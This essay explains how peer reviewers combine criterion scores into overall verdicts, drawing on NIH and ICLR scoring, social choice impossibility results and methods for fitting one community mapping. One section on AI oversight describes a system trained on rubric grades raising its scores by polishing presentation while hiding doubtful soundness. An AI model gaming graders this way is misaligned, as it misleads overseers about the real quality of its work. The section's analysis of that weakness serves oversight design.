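# How reviewers turn criterion scores into overall verdicts, and what it means for overseeing AI

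## From criterion scores to a verdict

In peer review, experts judge research before a funder pays for it or a journal or conference publishes it. Reviewers usually give a submission a criterion score for each of several aspects, such as novelty, soundness and clarity, and then one overall score. The overall score becomes a verdict when it decides whether the project is funded or the paper is published.

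Reviewers turn criterion scores into an overall score using a rule, called the mapping, which they may or may not be able to state. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, call it a preference function because it reflects what the reviewer cares about. They point out that doctors take the same step when they diagnose a patient from symptoms, as do travelers when they turn their opinions of a hotel's room and location into a star rating. Funders and conference organizers define their criteria at some length but say much less about the mapping, and some decline on principle to prescribe one.

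### Two review forms

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, changed its scoring in 2009. Until then a reviewer gave each application one number from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.1, which made 41 possible ratings. NIH had come to think this finer than reviewers could manage reliably, and scores had bunched towards the good end of the scale. NIH's *Enhancing Peer Review* (2008) describes the replacement. Before the review panel meets, each assigned reviewer scores the application from 1 to 9, with 1 the best, on five criteria:

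- significance: whether the project addresses an important problem
- investigators: whether the people suit the work
- innovation: whether the concepts or methods are new
- approach: whether the strategy, methods and analysis are well reasoned
- environment: whether the institution offers enough support and equipment

The same reviewer also gives an overall impact score from 1 to 9 for how likely the project is to have a sustained and powerful influence on its field.

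These scores are preliminary. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, who worked from the agency's internal records, explain in *NIH peer review* (2020) that an application typically has three assigned reviewers, whose average overall score determines whether the panel discusses it. Roughly half of applications are discussed. After the discussion, every eligible panel member gives a final overall score, and NIH multiplies the mean by ten, so results run from 10 (best) to 90. Part of the final number therefore comes from people who recorded no criterion scores for the application.

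NIH gave these reviewers no formula for combining criterion scores. In its answers to their questions, NIH tells them to weigh the criteria as appropriate for each application, and accepts that one criterion may outweigh the rest. A project with many minor weaknesses in approach can still earn a very strong overall score, and a design can be so flawed that it cancels out the project's significance. So the weights may properly change from one application to the next, even for the same reviewer, and a difference in weighting is not automatically a mistake.

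The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, uses a shorter form. For its 2026 meeting, it received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, and accepted 5,355 papers (ICLR, 2026). Reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). They then gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 10 the best, so a reviewer who placed a paper between a 4 and a 6 had to choose one. Area chairs, who handle the reviews for a set of papers, consider both the ratings and the discussion when they decide, so the average rating alone does not determine the outcome.

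ICLR asks its reviewers to answer four questions before making a recommendation: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. It assigns no weights to the answers. It also asks reviewers to give "one or two key reasons" for their recommendation, which fits poorly with the idea that they add up all their answers. One sample review in its guide ends with a list of faults that did not affect the score.

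### Simple forms of the mapping

The most familiar mapping is a weighted sum. The reviewer multiplies each criterion score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

overall = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here the x's are the criterion scores and the w's are the weights. If the weights add up to 1, the result stays on the same scale as the criteria. An extra point of soundness raises the result by the same amount for a brilliant paper as for a poor one, and strength on one criterion can always make up for weakness on another at a fixed rate.

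Under a minimum rule, the overall score equals the lowest criterion score, so only improving the weakest criterion can raise it. A gate is a narrower rule, under which a score below a set floor on a particular criterion decides the verdict, whatever the other scores. The 2009 NIH system had roughly this kind of gate alongside its scores. A panel could mark an application "Not Recommended for Further Consideration" over serious ethical problems in the protection of human subjects, and NIH could not then fund it.

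If no weight is negative, all of these mappings are monotone: a paper that scores at least as well as another on every criterion gets an overall score that is at least as good. (On the NIH scale, 1 is the best score, so lower is better.) Kitch and Shah assume only this about reviewers, and many different mappings satisfy it. The ICLR form allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sets of criterion scores, and a mapping has to assign an overall rating to each. The 2009 NIH form allows 9⁵, or 59,049.

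Suppose two reviewers both give a paper 4 for soundness, 2 for contribution and 3 for presentation. The first weights these criteria 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an overall score of 2.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 3.5. The second cares mostly about contribution and weights them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, for an overall score of 0.8 + 1.4 + 0.3 = 2.5. If the bar for acceptance is 3, the first reviewer accepts the paper and the second rejects it. A paper that scored 3 on every criterion would get an overall 3 from both reviewers, because each set of weights adds up to 1.

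| Mapping | Paper scoring 4, 2, 3 | Paper scoring 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.5, accept | 3.0, accept |
| Weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 2.5, reject | 3.0, accept |
| Minimum | 2, reject | 3, accept |
| Gate: contribution must reach 3 | reject | passes the gate |

The two reviewers disagree about the order of the two papers as well as the verdict. The reviewer who prizes soundness ranks the uneven paper above the even one, while the reviewer who prizes contribution ranks it below. Discussing the paper's soundness or contribution further won't resolve this, because they already agree on both. They also can't adopt a perfect rule, because impossibility results limit what any procedure for combining judgments can do.

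NIH has since partly stated how criterion scores should map to an overall score. For most research project grant applications due on or after January 25, 2025, NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* regroups the five criteria into three factors. Reviewers score importance (significance and innovation) and rigor and feasibility (the old approach criterion) from 1 to 9 each, and mark expertise and resources as sufficient or not. NIH's guide tells reviewers not to average the two scores (NIH, 2025). Instead, the importance score should limit how good the overall score can be. NIH reasons that good methods cannot make an unimportant project matter more.

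If an application scores 5 for importance and 1 for rigor, the average is 3, but under NIH's guidance the overall score can be no better than 5. If the two scores are reversed, the limit becomes 1, and the reviewer has to judge how much a middling 5 for rigor should worsen the overall score. NIH gives no number for that. In its training slides, NIH (2025) also says that a gap in expertise does not automatically make an application low impact. The new guidance prevents strong rigor from making up for weaker importance, but otherwise leaves reviewers to decide how the criteria affect the overall score.

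### Why overall scores differ

Reviewers may give a paper different overall scores because they disagree on the criterion scores. For example, one finds an error in a proof and scores soundness 2, while the other misses it and gives a 4. They may also agree on the criterion scores but combine them differently, as in the worked example. Or they may agree on both the scores and the weights, and think equally well of the paper, but use the overall scale differently. One might keep an 8 for the best paper of the year, while the other gives an 8 to anything worth publishing. A closer reading of the proof might settle the disagreement about soundness, but it wouldn't change how the reviewers weight the criteria, and agreeing on weights wouldn't stop a strict reviewer from giving lower overall scores.

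The last two causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Let x be the criterion scores, f(x) the merit the reviewer sees in the paper after weighing them, and g(f(x)) the number the reviewer enters, where g is how that person uses the scale. The record contains x and the final number but not f(x). A strict reviewer and a lenient one with the same weights will rank papers in the same order, whereas a reviewer with different weights will reverse some pairs. But seeing this takes many reviews by the same person, and the records contain only a few. ICLR's 2026 totals work out at about four reviews per reviewer, and Erosheva and colleagues had 139,216 NIH reviews by 19,197 people, or about seven each. Four ratings are too few to determine a rule that covers 64 possible cases, so studies of such records can reveal more about the mapping that reviewers share than about any one reviewer's own.

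NIH tries to manage both problems by instructing reviewers. *Scoring System and Procedure* asks them to consider the full range of the scale, though it expects fewer 1s and 9s than other scores. For the panel meeting, NIH's *Reviewer Guide* has the second and third reviewers explain whether they weighted the factors differently, even if they saw similar issues. The other panel members can then at least take a difference in mapping into account.

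Through the halo effect, a reviewer's general impression of a paper can pull its separate criterion scores towards each other. Everything so far has assumed that reviewers score the criteria first and combine them afterwards. But a reviewer who likes a paper from the first page may score its soundness, its contribution and even its presentation a little higher than each deserves. The overall judgment then partly determines the criterion scores, so a close fit between the two proves little about how the reviewer reached a verdict. Ordinary procedure can also make the scores fit more closely. Erosheva and colleagues note that when discussion moves an assigned NIH reviewer's overall score away from the preliminary one, NIH asks the reviewer to bring the written critique and criterion scores into line with the new score within 24 to 48 hours of the meeting. A study of only the final scores would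 therefore find more consistency than the original judgments had.

Reviewer noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same thing, either between reviewers or between occasions. It can enter through the criterion scores, the mapping or the use of the scale. Unlike bias, it has no direction, so averaging reduces it. If reviewers err independently, the mean of four scores has half the spread of a single score. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the reviewers share. If their weights for novelty vary around a sensible value, the average of a larger panel will be close to that value, but if they all give novelty too little weight, the average will settle on a weight that is too low.

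### Lee's account of commensuration bias

In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (2015), the philosopher Carole Lee was concerned mainly with shared tilts of this kind. Commensuration is a sociological term for converting distinct qualities into a single metric. Lee argued that bias can enter peer review when reviewers weight the criteria, as well as when they judge each one, and she distinguished several forms of it. A reviewer's weights may be idiosyncratic. They may also shift with the applicant's identity, which is social bias, as when a reviewer forgives a thin methods section in one person's proposal but not in another's. Finally, the weights reviewers share may defeat the aims of science.

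Lee, Erosheva and colleagues later tested for social bias in NIH applications from 2014 to 2016. They found some differences in how reviewers weighted individual criteria for black and white applicants, but the combined effect on overall scores was negligible. The racial gap in overall scores was already present in the criterion scores.

Most of the 2015 paper concerns weights that work against science's own goals. This stretches the usual meaning of bias, because a field could apply the same weights impartially to everybody and still count as biased. Conversely, Lee allows that a well-chosen mix of partial reviewers might best serve a community's aims. Kitch and Shah use the same term more narrowly, for the distance between a review's overall rating and the rating that the community's shared mapping would give to the same criterion scores. In a field that undervalues novelty, a reviewer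 who gives it proper weight is therefore biased by Kitch and Shah's measure, while on Lee's account the fault lies with the field. Kitch and Shah's measure also counts a reviewer's general strictness as bias, although strictness has nothing to do with weights.

Lee's example from journals is their neglect of null results (studies that find no statistically significant effect) and replications, both of which science needs to correct its record. In a survey she cites of 4,600 papers, the share reporting significant results ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. Among social science editors, 72% thought new effects were more important for their journal than successful replications, and 58% thought they were more important than failed ones. The editors' answers are direct evidence of a preference, but the publication figures are weaker evidence about reviewers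 because, as Lee says, the main cause seems to be that authors do not submit null results, partly because they expect rejection. A reviewer who reads "significance" as statistical significance will also give a null result a low score on that criterion, and changing the weights would not correct that score.

Grant funders say they want creative, frontier-moving work, but in a regression on NIH applications from 2010, innovation independently contributed much less to the overall score than approach did. A high mark for innovation may also bring a lower one for approach. In a survey of 288 reviewers for an NIH program meant for pioneering research, reviewers associated the most innovative projects with unproven or difficult techniques. Program officers, the agency staff who recommend awards, could correct for this. Those at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reported spending only 1 to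 3% of their resources on highly innovative proposals with lower scores, though they had authority to spend more. Lee expects applicants to respond by playing down what is new in their plans or by not proposing such plans.

The small weight reviewers give to innovation may still be appropriate, though. Lee concedes that the future impact of innovative projects is hard to judge. If reviewers' innovation scores are mostly guesswork, a sensible panel would give them little weight even if it valued innovation most. Showing that the weight is too small would require evidence of how well the scores predict what funded projects achieve, which Lee does not provide.

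Her remedies range from the single reviewer to the whole research community. An institution can tell reviewers how to weigh the criteria, as NIH now does with its limit on the overall score. It can add a criterion, as NSF did with transformative potential, or drop one, as the journals PLOS ONE and PeerJ do by asking reviewers to judge technical soundness but not significance. Editors and program officers can reserve some places for work that excels on a neglected criterion. They can also adopt coarser scales, which produce more ties that policy can then break. NIH proposed a similar change in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). It would still calculate the final score but release only a category, either "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed".

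Lee also thinks that accepting more submissions would help, and she has some evidence for this. In a comparison of grant programs at Norway's national research council, novelty carried more weight in the programs that funded a larger share of their proposals. She also suggests separate funding streams for risky work, and new outlets such as data repositories and research prizes. She offers all of these as options, without ranking them.

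### The same step in overseeing AI

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. In one common approach, a person or a language model acting as an AI judge grades an output against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as accuracy, completeness and safety. Those grades must then be turned into a decision to accept the output, reject it or reward the system that produced it. How they are combined matters as much here as it does for a grant panel. Under a weighted sum, a computer program with one dangerous flaw can pass because its code is tidy and its documentation is complete. A gate on safety would stop it, provided that the judge notices the flaw. The overseer may also be able to check only some of the criteria. For example, it is much easier to see whether a long proof is well laid out than whether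 it is correct. If good presentation can offset doubtful soundness, a system trained on the resulting scores can raise them by improving its presentation alone.

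## What theory says about combining criteria

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many rankings or ratings into one. Its best-known theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, is that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of conditions that all look reasonable. The same mathematics applies to how one reviewer combines criterion scores, with the criteria as voters, and to how a community whose reviewers map scores to verdicts differently can settle on one mapping, with the reviewers as voters.

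### One reviewer and several criteria

In *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Heesen (2021) applies Arrow's theorem to a reviewer scoring a batch of grant proposals and concludes that in many cases the reviewer cannot avoid commensuration bias. He builds on Lee's account but defines the bias more strictly and splits it into two types.

Proposal-independent commensuration bias occurs when one criterion counts for too much, whatever the proposal. Lee argued that particular criteria were overweighted, which required a view on how much weight they deserve. Heesen counts only the extreme case as bias, where a higher score on one criterion always brings a higher overall score and the other criteria can only break ties. Proposal-dependent commensuration bias occurs when two proposals with identical criterion scores get different overall scores. This could result from prejudice,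 as when a reviewer marks a proposal down because a woman wrote it, or from judging each proposal against the others in the pile.

Under these definitions, a reviewer is biased if they give different overall scores to two applications with the same criterion scores, which can happen when they follow NIH's advice to weigh the criteria as appropriate for each application. A reviewer who always gives contribution seven times the weight of presentation is not biased, as long as the other criteria can still change the order.

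Heesen sets four conditions for any rule that turns a batch of criterion scores into overall scores:

- Universal domain: the rule gives overall scores for every possible combination of criterion scores.
- Weak Pareto: a proposal that scores higher than another on every criterion gets a higher overall score.
- Non-dominance: no single criterion settles the order of every pair of proposals regardless of the other criteria.
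- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two proposals depends only on their own criterion scores, and not on how a third proposal scored.

He also assumes that scores on a criterion show the order of the proposals, and perhaps how far apart they are, but that nobody can meaningfully compare scores on different criteria. Under that assumption, no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three proposals. This is Arrow's theorem, which the economist Amartya Sen extended in 1970 to scores with meaningful differences.

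Ranking proposals by significance alone violates non-dominance. Preferring whichever of two proposals wins on most criteria can produce a cycle, which no set of overall scores can express. For example, if three proposals rank A-B-C on significance, B-C-A on innovation and C-A-B on approach, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria.

Another rule gives a proposal two points for ranking first on a criterion, one for second and none for third. Suppose A scores 8 for significance and 5 for innovation, while B scores 6 and 7. If C scores 7 and 3, A gets 2 + 1 = 3 points and B gets 0 + 2 = 2, so A wins. If C scores 3 and 6 instead, A gets 2 + 0 = 2 and B gets 1 + 2 = 3, so B wins. This breaks independence, because the order of A and B reversed even though their scores stayed the same.

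Reviewers might reasonably object to the independence condition. In Heesen's example, two proposals have identical scores, but one compares antibiotics and the other studies the genetics of heart disease. If the pile already has several strong proposals on antibiotics, a reviewer may want to favor the genetics project, and with a different pile the reviewer might favor the antibiotics project. Heesen has some sympathy with this, though he notes that NIH tells reviewers not to compare applications with each other. He answers more generally that any good reason for ranking two proposals differently should be among the criteria, and that the difference is a bias if the reviewer cannot name such a reason. If uniqueness were the reason, for instance, it would get its own score, and the two proposals would no longer have identical scores.

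This answer makes the condition hard to dispute but also makes the bias hard to detect. NIH records scores only for its official criteria. When two applications with the same recorded scores get different overall scores, the reviewer may have been inconsistent, or may have had a good reason that the form had no place to record.

Other philosophers have questioned universal domain, arguing that some combinations of scores can never arise. Heesen replies that reviewers of the same proposal disagree about its criterion scores, so the scores are partly subjective and unexpected combinations may still arise.

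### Why comparability matters

The assumption that scores on different criteria are not comparable rules out a weighted sum, even though a weighted sum seems to meet all four conditions. It works for any scores, it ranks a proposal higher if it is better on every criterion, it lets several criteria count, and its ranking of two proposals doesn't depend on a third.

Suppose one proposal scores 8 and 4 on two criteria and another scores 5 and 6. If the funder adds the scores, the first proposal wins by 12 to 11. If the scale for the second criterion had been twice as long, the same judgments would have produced scores of (8, 8) and (5, 12), and the second proposal would have won by 17 to 16. Doubling the scale has the same effect as doubling the weight, so a weight is meaningful only once someone has fixed what a point on each scale is worth. Heesen therefore requires the ranking to stay the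 same whichever units the funder picks.

Other rules run into similar trouble:

| Rule | (8, 4) against (5, 6) | Second scale doubled | 4 added to every score on the first scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 against 11 | 16 against 17 | 16 against 15 |
| Product | 32 against 30 | 64 against 60 | 48 against 54 |
| Minimum | 4 against 5 | 8 against 5 | 4 against 6 |

When criterion scores are multiplied, changing a criterion's units doesn't affect the ranking of proposals, but moving its zero point can. If each criterion had a true zero, as weight and length do, nobody could move it, and multiplying would be a legitimate way around the theorem. Heesen doubts that criteria have a true zero, because it would then have to make sense to call one proposal twice as innovative as another.

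The minimum rule and the sum require reviewers to make different comparisons. Under the minimum rule, they must be able to compare levels, such as a 5 for rigor with a 6 for importance. NIH's current guidance, under which the importance score limits the overall score, also requires comparing levels, because a 5 for importance has to correspond to a 5 overall. To use a sum, reviewers must be able to compare differences, such as how many points of importance a one-point gain on rigor is worth. They don't have to compare levels, which is why adding 4 to every score on one scale doesn't change the order under the sum. A gate requires neither comparison, because reviewers can set a passing score for soundness using the soundness scale alone. But a gate only separates proposals that pass from those that fail, and ranking the ones that pass still requires a way to compare scores on different criteria.

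Heesen claims that criterion scores don't support comparisons between criteria, even when the scoring form stays fixed. He thinks reviewers would say that differences in scores "should be interpreted more qualitatively", though he offers no survey or experiment to show it. Reviewers do compare criteria regularly, for example when they decide that good methods don't make up for a dull question. But two reviewers can give the same criterion scores and still make that trade differently, so the comparison must come from something other than the scores. Heesen's result is therefore strongest as a limit on what criterion scores can settle by themselves. It doesn't show that a reviewer with a view about what matters must be confused.

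### Would verbal anchors make criteria comparable?

Heesen accepts that his theorem would not hold if criteria were comparable. A natural way to try to make them comparable is to label every scale with the same words, as ICLR does when it asks reviewers to rate soundness, presentation and contribution from poor to excellent.

Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, propose a scoring rule for scientists choosing between theories, modelled on a committee grading research proposals. The scientist gives each theory one of five verdicts on each criterion, from "insufficient" (1 point) to "very high" (5 points), and chooses the theory with the highest total. Gaertner and Wüthrich show that this rule meets Arrow's conditions once they restate those conditions for numerical scores.

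The standard for earning a verdict can differ between criteria. High accuracy might mean that a prediction matches the data to a certain number of decimal places, while high simplicity might mean that a theory's main equation has a neat solution. But a given verdict has to count for the same amount under every criterion, or as they put it, "sufficient means sufficient". They concede that this is a complicated mental exercise for scientists, and they present their procedure as a standard for judging choices rather than a description of how scientists make them.

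The same rating may not be worth the same amount on every criterion. A reviewer who rates a paper's presentation "excellent" may mean only that it is excellent by the standards of presentation. Adding up the ratings makes sense only if the step from "good" to "excellent" is worth as much for presentation as for soundness, or if weights correct for the difference.

A common scale removes the impossibility, but the winner can still depend on how many verdicts the scale has. In an example from the same paper, Anna and Peter compare two theories on three criteria and agree about which theory is better on each. Anna uses three verdicts, worth 3, 2 and 1. She gives the first theory 3, 1 and 1 and the second 1, 2 and 2, so they tie at 5. Peter uses only two verdicts, worth 2 and 1. He gives the first theory 2, 1 and 1 and the second 1, 2 and 2, so the second wins by 5 to 4.

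In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) drops the assumption that verdicts are evenly spaced, keeping a single scale of grades for all the criteria but using only their order. He finds that infinitely many rules then meet conditions similar to Arrow's. Adding up points is one of them, though the number of points for each grade is arbitrary and a single mistaken grade always affects the total. To limit the influence of mistakes, he adds a condition. Suppose theory A ranks at least as high as theory B overall, but one criterion favors B. Exaggerating the grades on that criterion should then neither improve B's result nor worsen A's. No rule meets this condition for every pair of theories, but exactly one meets it for polarized pairs, where the higher a criterion grades one theory, the lower it grades the other.

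That rule is majority judgment, which *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) recommends for elections. It gives each candidate, or here each theory, its median grade and breaks ties using the grades on either side of the median. A serious drawback for peer review is that, with equal weights, a paper with excellent presentation and contribution but poor soundness gets a median grade of excellent. Preventing this would require a gate on soundness or giving soundness more than half the total weight.

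People can also mean different things by the same grade. Morreau (2016), in *Grading in Groups*, shows that combined grades can sometimes reliably reflect what the graders think when everyone is known to use the same thresholds, but often cannot otherwise. *The wisdom of collective grading* cites earlier work on risk assessment that identified the variable use of verbal labels as a problem. Different thresholds can also help, because a harsh grader can distinguish between two papers that a lenient colleague would both call excellent. Morreau (2020), in *Supergrading*, describes a method by which a group with diverse standards can tell more items apart, and can outperform a less diverse group whose members are individually better graders.

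More specific anchors might work better than general words of praise. A form could define a 4 on any criterion as "strong enough on this criterion to justify acceptance if the others are adequate". Scores on all criteria would then refer to the acceptance decision. But reviewers would have to build their own weighting into each criterion score. Two reviewers who found the same flaws in a proof, but cared about rigor to different degrees, would then disagree about the soundness score instead of the overall score. Verbal anchors can make criteria comparable if reviewers apply them in the same way across criteria, but none of these papers tests whether reviewers do.

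### Several reviewers

A funder also has to combine different reviewers' overall scores. Heesen shows that the same theorem applies if scores are not comparable between reviewers. In that case, with three or more proposals, any rule that meets universal domain, weak Pareto and independence lets one reviewer overrule all the others.

Heesen thinks there is a realistic solution here. An agency can tell reviewers which scores to give to proposals that should definitely get funding, should get it if possible, or are borderline. If reviewers then mean the same thing by the same number, a weighted average of their scores meets all the conditions. NIH's plain average is one such rule. He acknowledges that some reviewers will stay harsher than others whatever the instructions.

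Giving the funder every reviewer's score on every criterion does not remove the problem either. Heesen draws here on results by the economist Kevin Roberts and the philosopher Christian List. With three or more proposals, a rule that meets universal domain, weak Pareto and independence has these consequences:

| Scores comparable between reviewers? | Scores comparable between criteria? | Consequence |
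|---|---|---|
| No | No | One reviewer's score on one criterion dominates |
| Yes | No | One criterion dominates |
| No | Yes | One reviewer dominates |
| Yes | Yes | No reviewer or criterion has to dominate |

Training a panel to use the scale in the same way therefore helps reduce differences between strict and lenient reviewers, but it does not help with the problem of combining criteria.

The order of the steps can matter as well. A panel could combine each reviewer's criterion scores first and then combine the reviewers, or it could settle on a panel score for each criterion first. With averages and a weighted sum that everyone shares, both routes give the same answer. With medians they may not. Boyer-Kassem gives an example in which three scientists grade two theories on three criteria, and the same grades could equally come from three reviewers of two papers:

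| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Median for the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A, criterion 1 | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Paper A, criterion 2 | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Paper A, criterion 3 | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Paper A, median for the reviewer | Good | Good | Fair | |
| Paper B, criterion 1 | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Paper B, criterion 2 | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
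| Paper B, criterion 3 | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Paper B, median for the reviewer | Good | Fair | Fair | |

If the panel starts with the reviewers, paper A gets Good and paper B gets Fair, but the verdicts swap if it starts with the criteria. The grades are the same in both cases, so a panel that uses medians has to choose an order and justify it.

### Fitting one mapping to a community

Heesen's rules use only criterion scores. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, also use reviewers' overall scores, and look for the single mapping from criterion scores to overall scores that best fits the whole community's reviews. Their example is a very novel paper that most of the community would welcome, but that is assigned to a few reviewers who care mainly about extensive experiments.

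They preferred to learn from reviews how criterion scores map to overall verdicts, because writing the mapping by hand had gone badly. In 2013 the organizers of AAAI, a large AI conference, told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and had no 1s. A clearly written but boring paper could qualify, and many reviewers ignored the instructions.

Write xᵢₐ for the criterion scores that reviewer i gives paper a, and yᵢₐ for the overall score. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that each reviewer has some monotone mapping in mind, which may differ from everyone else's. Among all monotone mappings f, they choose the one that minimizes this loss:

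L(p,q) = { Σᵢ [ Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|ᵖ ]^(q/p) }^(1/q)

For each review, the formula takes the gap between the reviewer's overall score and the score f gives. It combines each reviewer's gaps using the exponent p, then combines the reviewers' totals using the exponent q. Suppose the gaps are 3 and 4 for one reviewer, and 0 and 5 for another. The reviewers' totals are 7 and 5 with p = 1, but both are 5 with p = 2, because squaring gives a large gap more weight. Raising q gives more influence to the reviewers whom f fits worst. With p = q = 1, the loss is the sum of all the gaps, which is 12 here.

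Once they have f, they replace each overall score with f(xᵢₐ), which applies the community's mapping to the reviewer's criterion scores instead of the reviewer's own. The conference can then combine each paper's new scores, for instance by taking their average or median.

The method fits one mapping, f, to all reviewers because most reviewers handle too few papers to reveal their own. f only has to be monotone, so it could be close to a weighted sum, a minimum rule or a gate, or something that no simple formula describes. Doubling one criterion's scale for everyone would not change the fitted scores, because only the order of the scores on each criterion matters. Heesen's theorem does not apply, because reviewers' overall scores show how they trade one criterion against another. f therefore inherits those trade-offs, including any bias toward certain criteria that the whole field shares.

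### Why p = q = 1, and why the answer is a median

There are no correct overall scores against which to test different values of p and q. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore borrow the method of social choice theory, and ask which values satisfy three axioms:

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the fitted mapping gives it that score too.
- Efficiency: if one paper's overall scores, sorted from lowest to highest, are each at least as high as another's, the first paper's fitted score is at least as high.
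- Strategyproofness: no reviewer can bring the fitted scores closer to their own opinion by misreporting their overall scores.

They state these axioms for a simplified setting in which every reviewer reviews every paper, and reviewers agree on each paper's criterion scores but disagree about how to map those scores to an overall verdict. In that setting, they prove that L(p,q) aggregation satisfies all three axioms if and only if p = q = 1.

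When p = q = 1 and reviewers agree on a paper's criterion scores, the paper has one fitted score, and its loss is the sum of the distances between that score and the reviewers' overall scores. The median minimizes this sum. Suppose three reviewers give a paper overall scores of 5, 6 and 9. A fitted score of 6 is 1, 0 and 3 points away from them, for a total of 4. Moving it to 7 brings it closer to one reviewer's score but further from the other two, so the total rises to 5. Moving it to 5 also raises the total to 5. With an even number of reviewers, any value from the lower middle score to the upper one minimizes the sum, and a tie-breaking rule picks the lowest.

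The medians are also monotonic without any adjustment. If one paper scores at least as well as another on every criterion, each reviewer gives it at least as high an overall score, so its median score is at least as high.

A median is hard to manipulate. Suppose a reviewer gave the paper 5, the median is 6, and the reviewer wants a lower result. Changing the 5 to a 1 leaves the median at 6, and changing it to something above 6 could only raise the median. With any q above 1, a reviewer can shift the result by exaggerating. If two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, the fitted score is 0.5, and the more favorable reviewer can raise it to the desired 1 by reporting a 2.

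When q = 1 and p is finite but above 1, a paper with better scores can get a lower fitted score. Suppose three reviewers give one paper 2, 0 and 0 and another paper 0, 1 and 0. The first paper's scores, when sorted, are at least as high at every position, but with p = 2 its fitted score is about 0.25 and the second paper's is about 0.30. The method treats each reviewer's pair of scores as a point on a plane and finds the spot with the smallest total distance to the three points (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Moving the first point further out along its axis can pull that spot towards the other axis. When p is infinite and q = 1, the method breaks consensus. Only each reviewer's largest error counts, so the mapping can get an agreed score wrong without adding to the loss.

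### What the median ignores

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that the median discards too much information. If four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, both papers get a fitted score of 8, even though the reviewers clearly think better of the second. The averages, 6.75 and 8.25, reflect that difference.

Barceló and colleagues propose a stricter axiom called consistency. It requires efficiency, and also that a paper's fitted score be strictly higher than another's if its sorted scores are each at least as high and at least one is higher. The median violates this axiom. When reviewers agree on the criterion scores, L(p,q) aggregation satisfies it whenever p and q are equal and greater than 1. For example, with p = q = 2, the fitted score is the ordinary average.

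Barceló and colleagues prove that no continuous method of combining overall scores can be strategyproof if it satisfies consensus and consistency, whether or not it uses L(p,q). A method is continuous if a small enough change in the overall scores causes only a small change in the result.

The argument needs only two reviewers. Suppose one gives a paper a 4 and the other gives it a 6. Consensus and consistency place the result strictly between 4 and 6, at some value s. (Continuity covers methods in which one paper's result also depends on the scores of another.) Now suppose the first reviewer's honest score was s. Reporting it would give a result above s, because two scores of s would give exactly s, and 6 is higher than s. By reporting 4 instead, the first reviewer gets exactly s. Under averaging, for example, a reviewer who thinks the paper deserves a 5 can turn a result of 5.5 into 5 by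 reporting a 4.

Which axiom to give up depends on what usually causes an outlying score. The 3 in the first set could come from a rival with a grudge, in which case it is good that the median ignores it, or from the only reviewer who found the error in the proof. The median and the average each treat the score the same way in both cases, so the average gives a grudge as much weight as the discovery of an error. The conference would have to read the review to find out which case it has, because it can't work this out from the overall scores alone.

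### When reviewers also disagree on the criteria

Reviewers rarely agree on every criterion score. Noothigattu and colleagues state that conferences can use their method without assuming such agreement, and that only the theorem depends on it. Barceló and colleagues show that without this agreement, none of the three original axioms holds for any values of p and q. This is partly because consensus and efficiency refer only to overall scores, while the fitted mapping also depends on criterion scores.

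Two of the failed axioms hold once Barceló and colleagues restate them. If reviewers agree on a paper's criterion scores as well as its overall score, the method gives it that overall score. If one paper is at least as good as another on both kinds of score, the method with p = q = 1 gives it a result at least as high. Their own consistency axiom fails for all finite p and q above 1, even when they restate it.

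Suppose there is only one criterion. Reviewer 1 gives paper A a criterion score of 6 and an overall score of 2, and gives paper B a 5 and a 1. Reviewer 2 gives A a 5 and a 3, and gives B a 4 and a 2. Both reviewers score A higher than B on the criterion and overall. But the fitted mapping can assign only one overall score to a criterion score of 5, so it replaces the 1 from reviewer 1 and the 3 from reviewer 2 with a 2. Every overall score is then 2, and the papers tie.

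Strategyproofness fails more dramatically. In another example with one criterion and p = q = 1, three reviewers assess two papers. Filling in numbers that fit the pattern of the example gives:

| | Paper A: criterion, overall | Paper B: criterion, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 3, 4 | 5.9, 8 |
| Reviewer 2 | 6, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Reviewer 3 | 6, 4 | 7, 8 |

Reviewer 1 gives paper B an overall 8 for a criterion score of 5.9, but reviewers 2 and 3 both give paper A only a 4 for a criterion score of 6. A monotone mapping cannot give 5.9 a higher overall score than 6. The smallest adjustment that fixes this is to lower reviewer 1's 8 to a 4, which leaves paper B with scores of 4, 4 and 8 and a median of 4. If reviewer 1 reports 6.1 instead of 5.9, the conflict disappears, and paper B has scores of 8, 4 and 8. Its median rises to 8 while paper A's stays at 4, which matches reviewer 1's own opinions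 of the two papers. Any misreport that crosses 6, however small, would produce the same jump.

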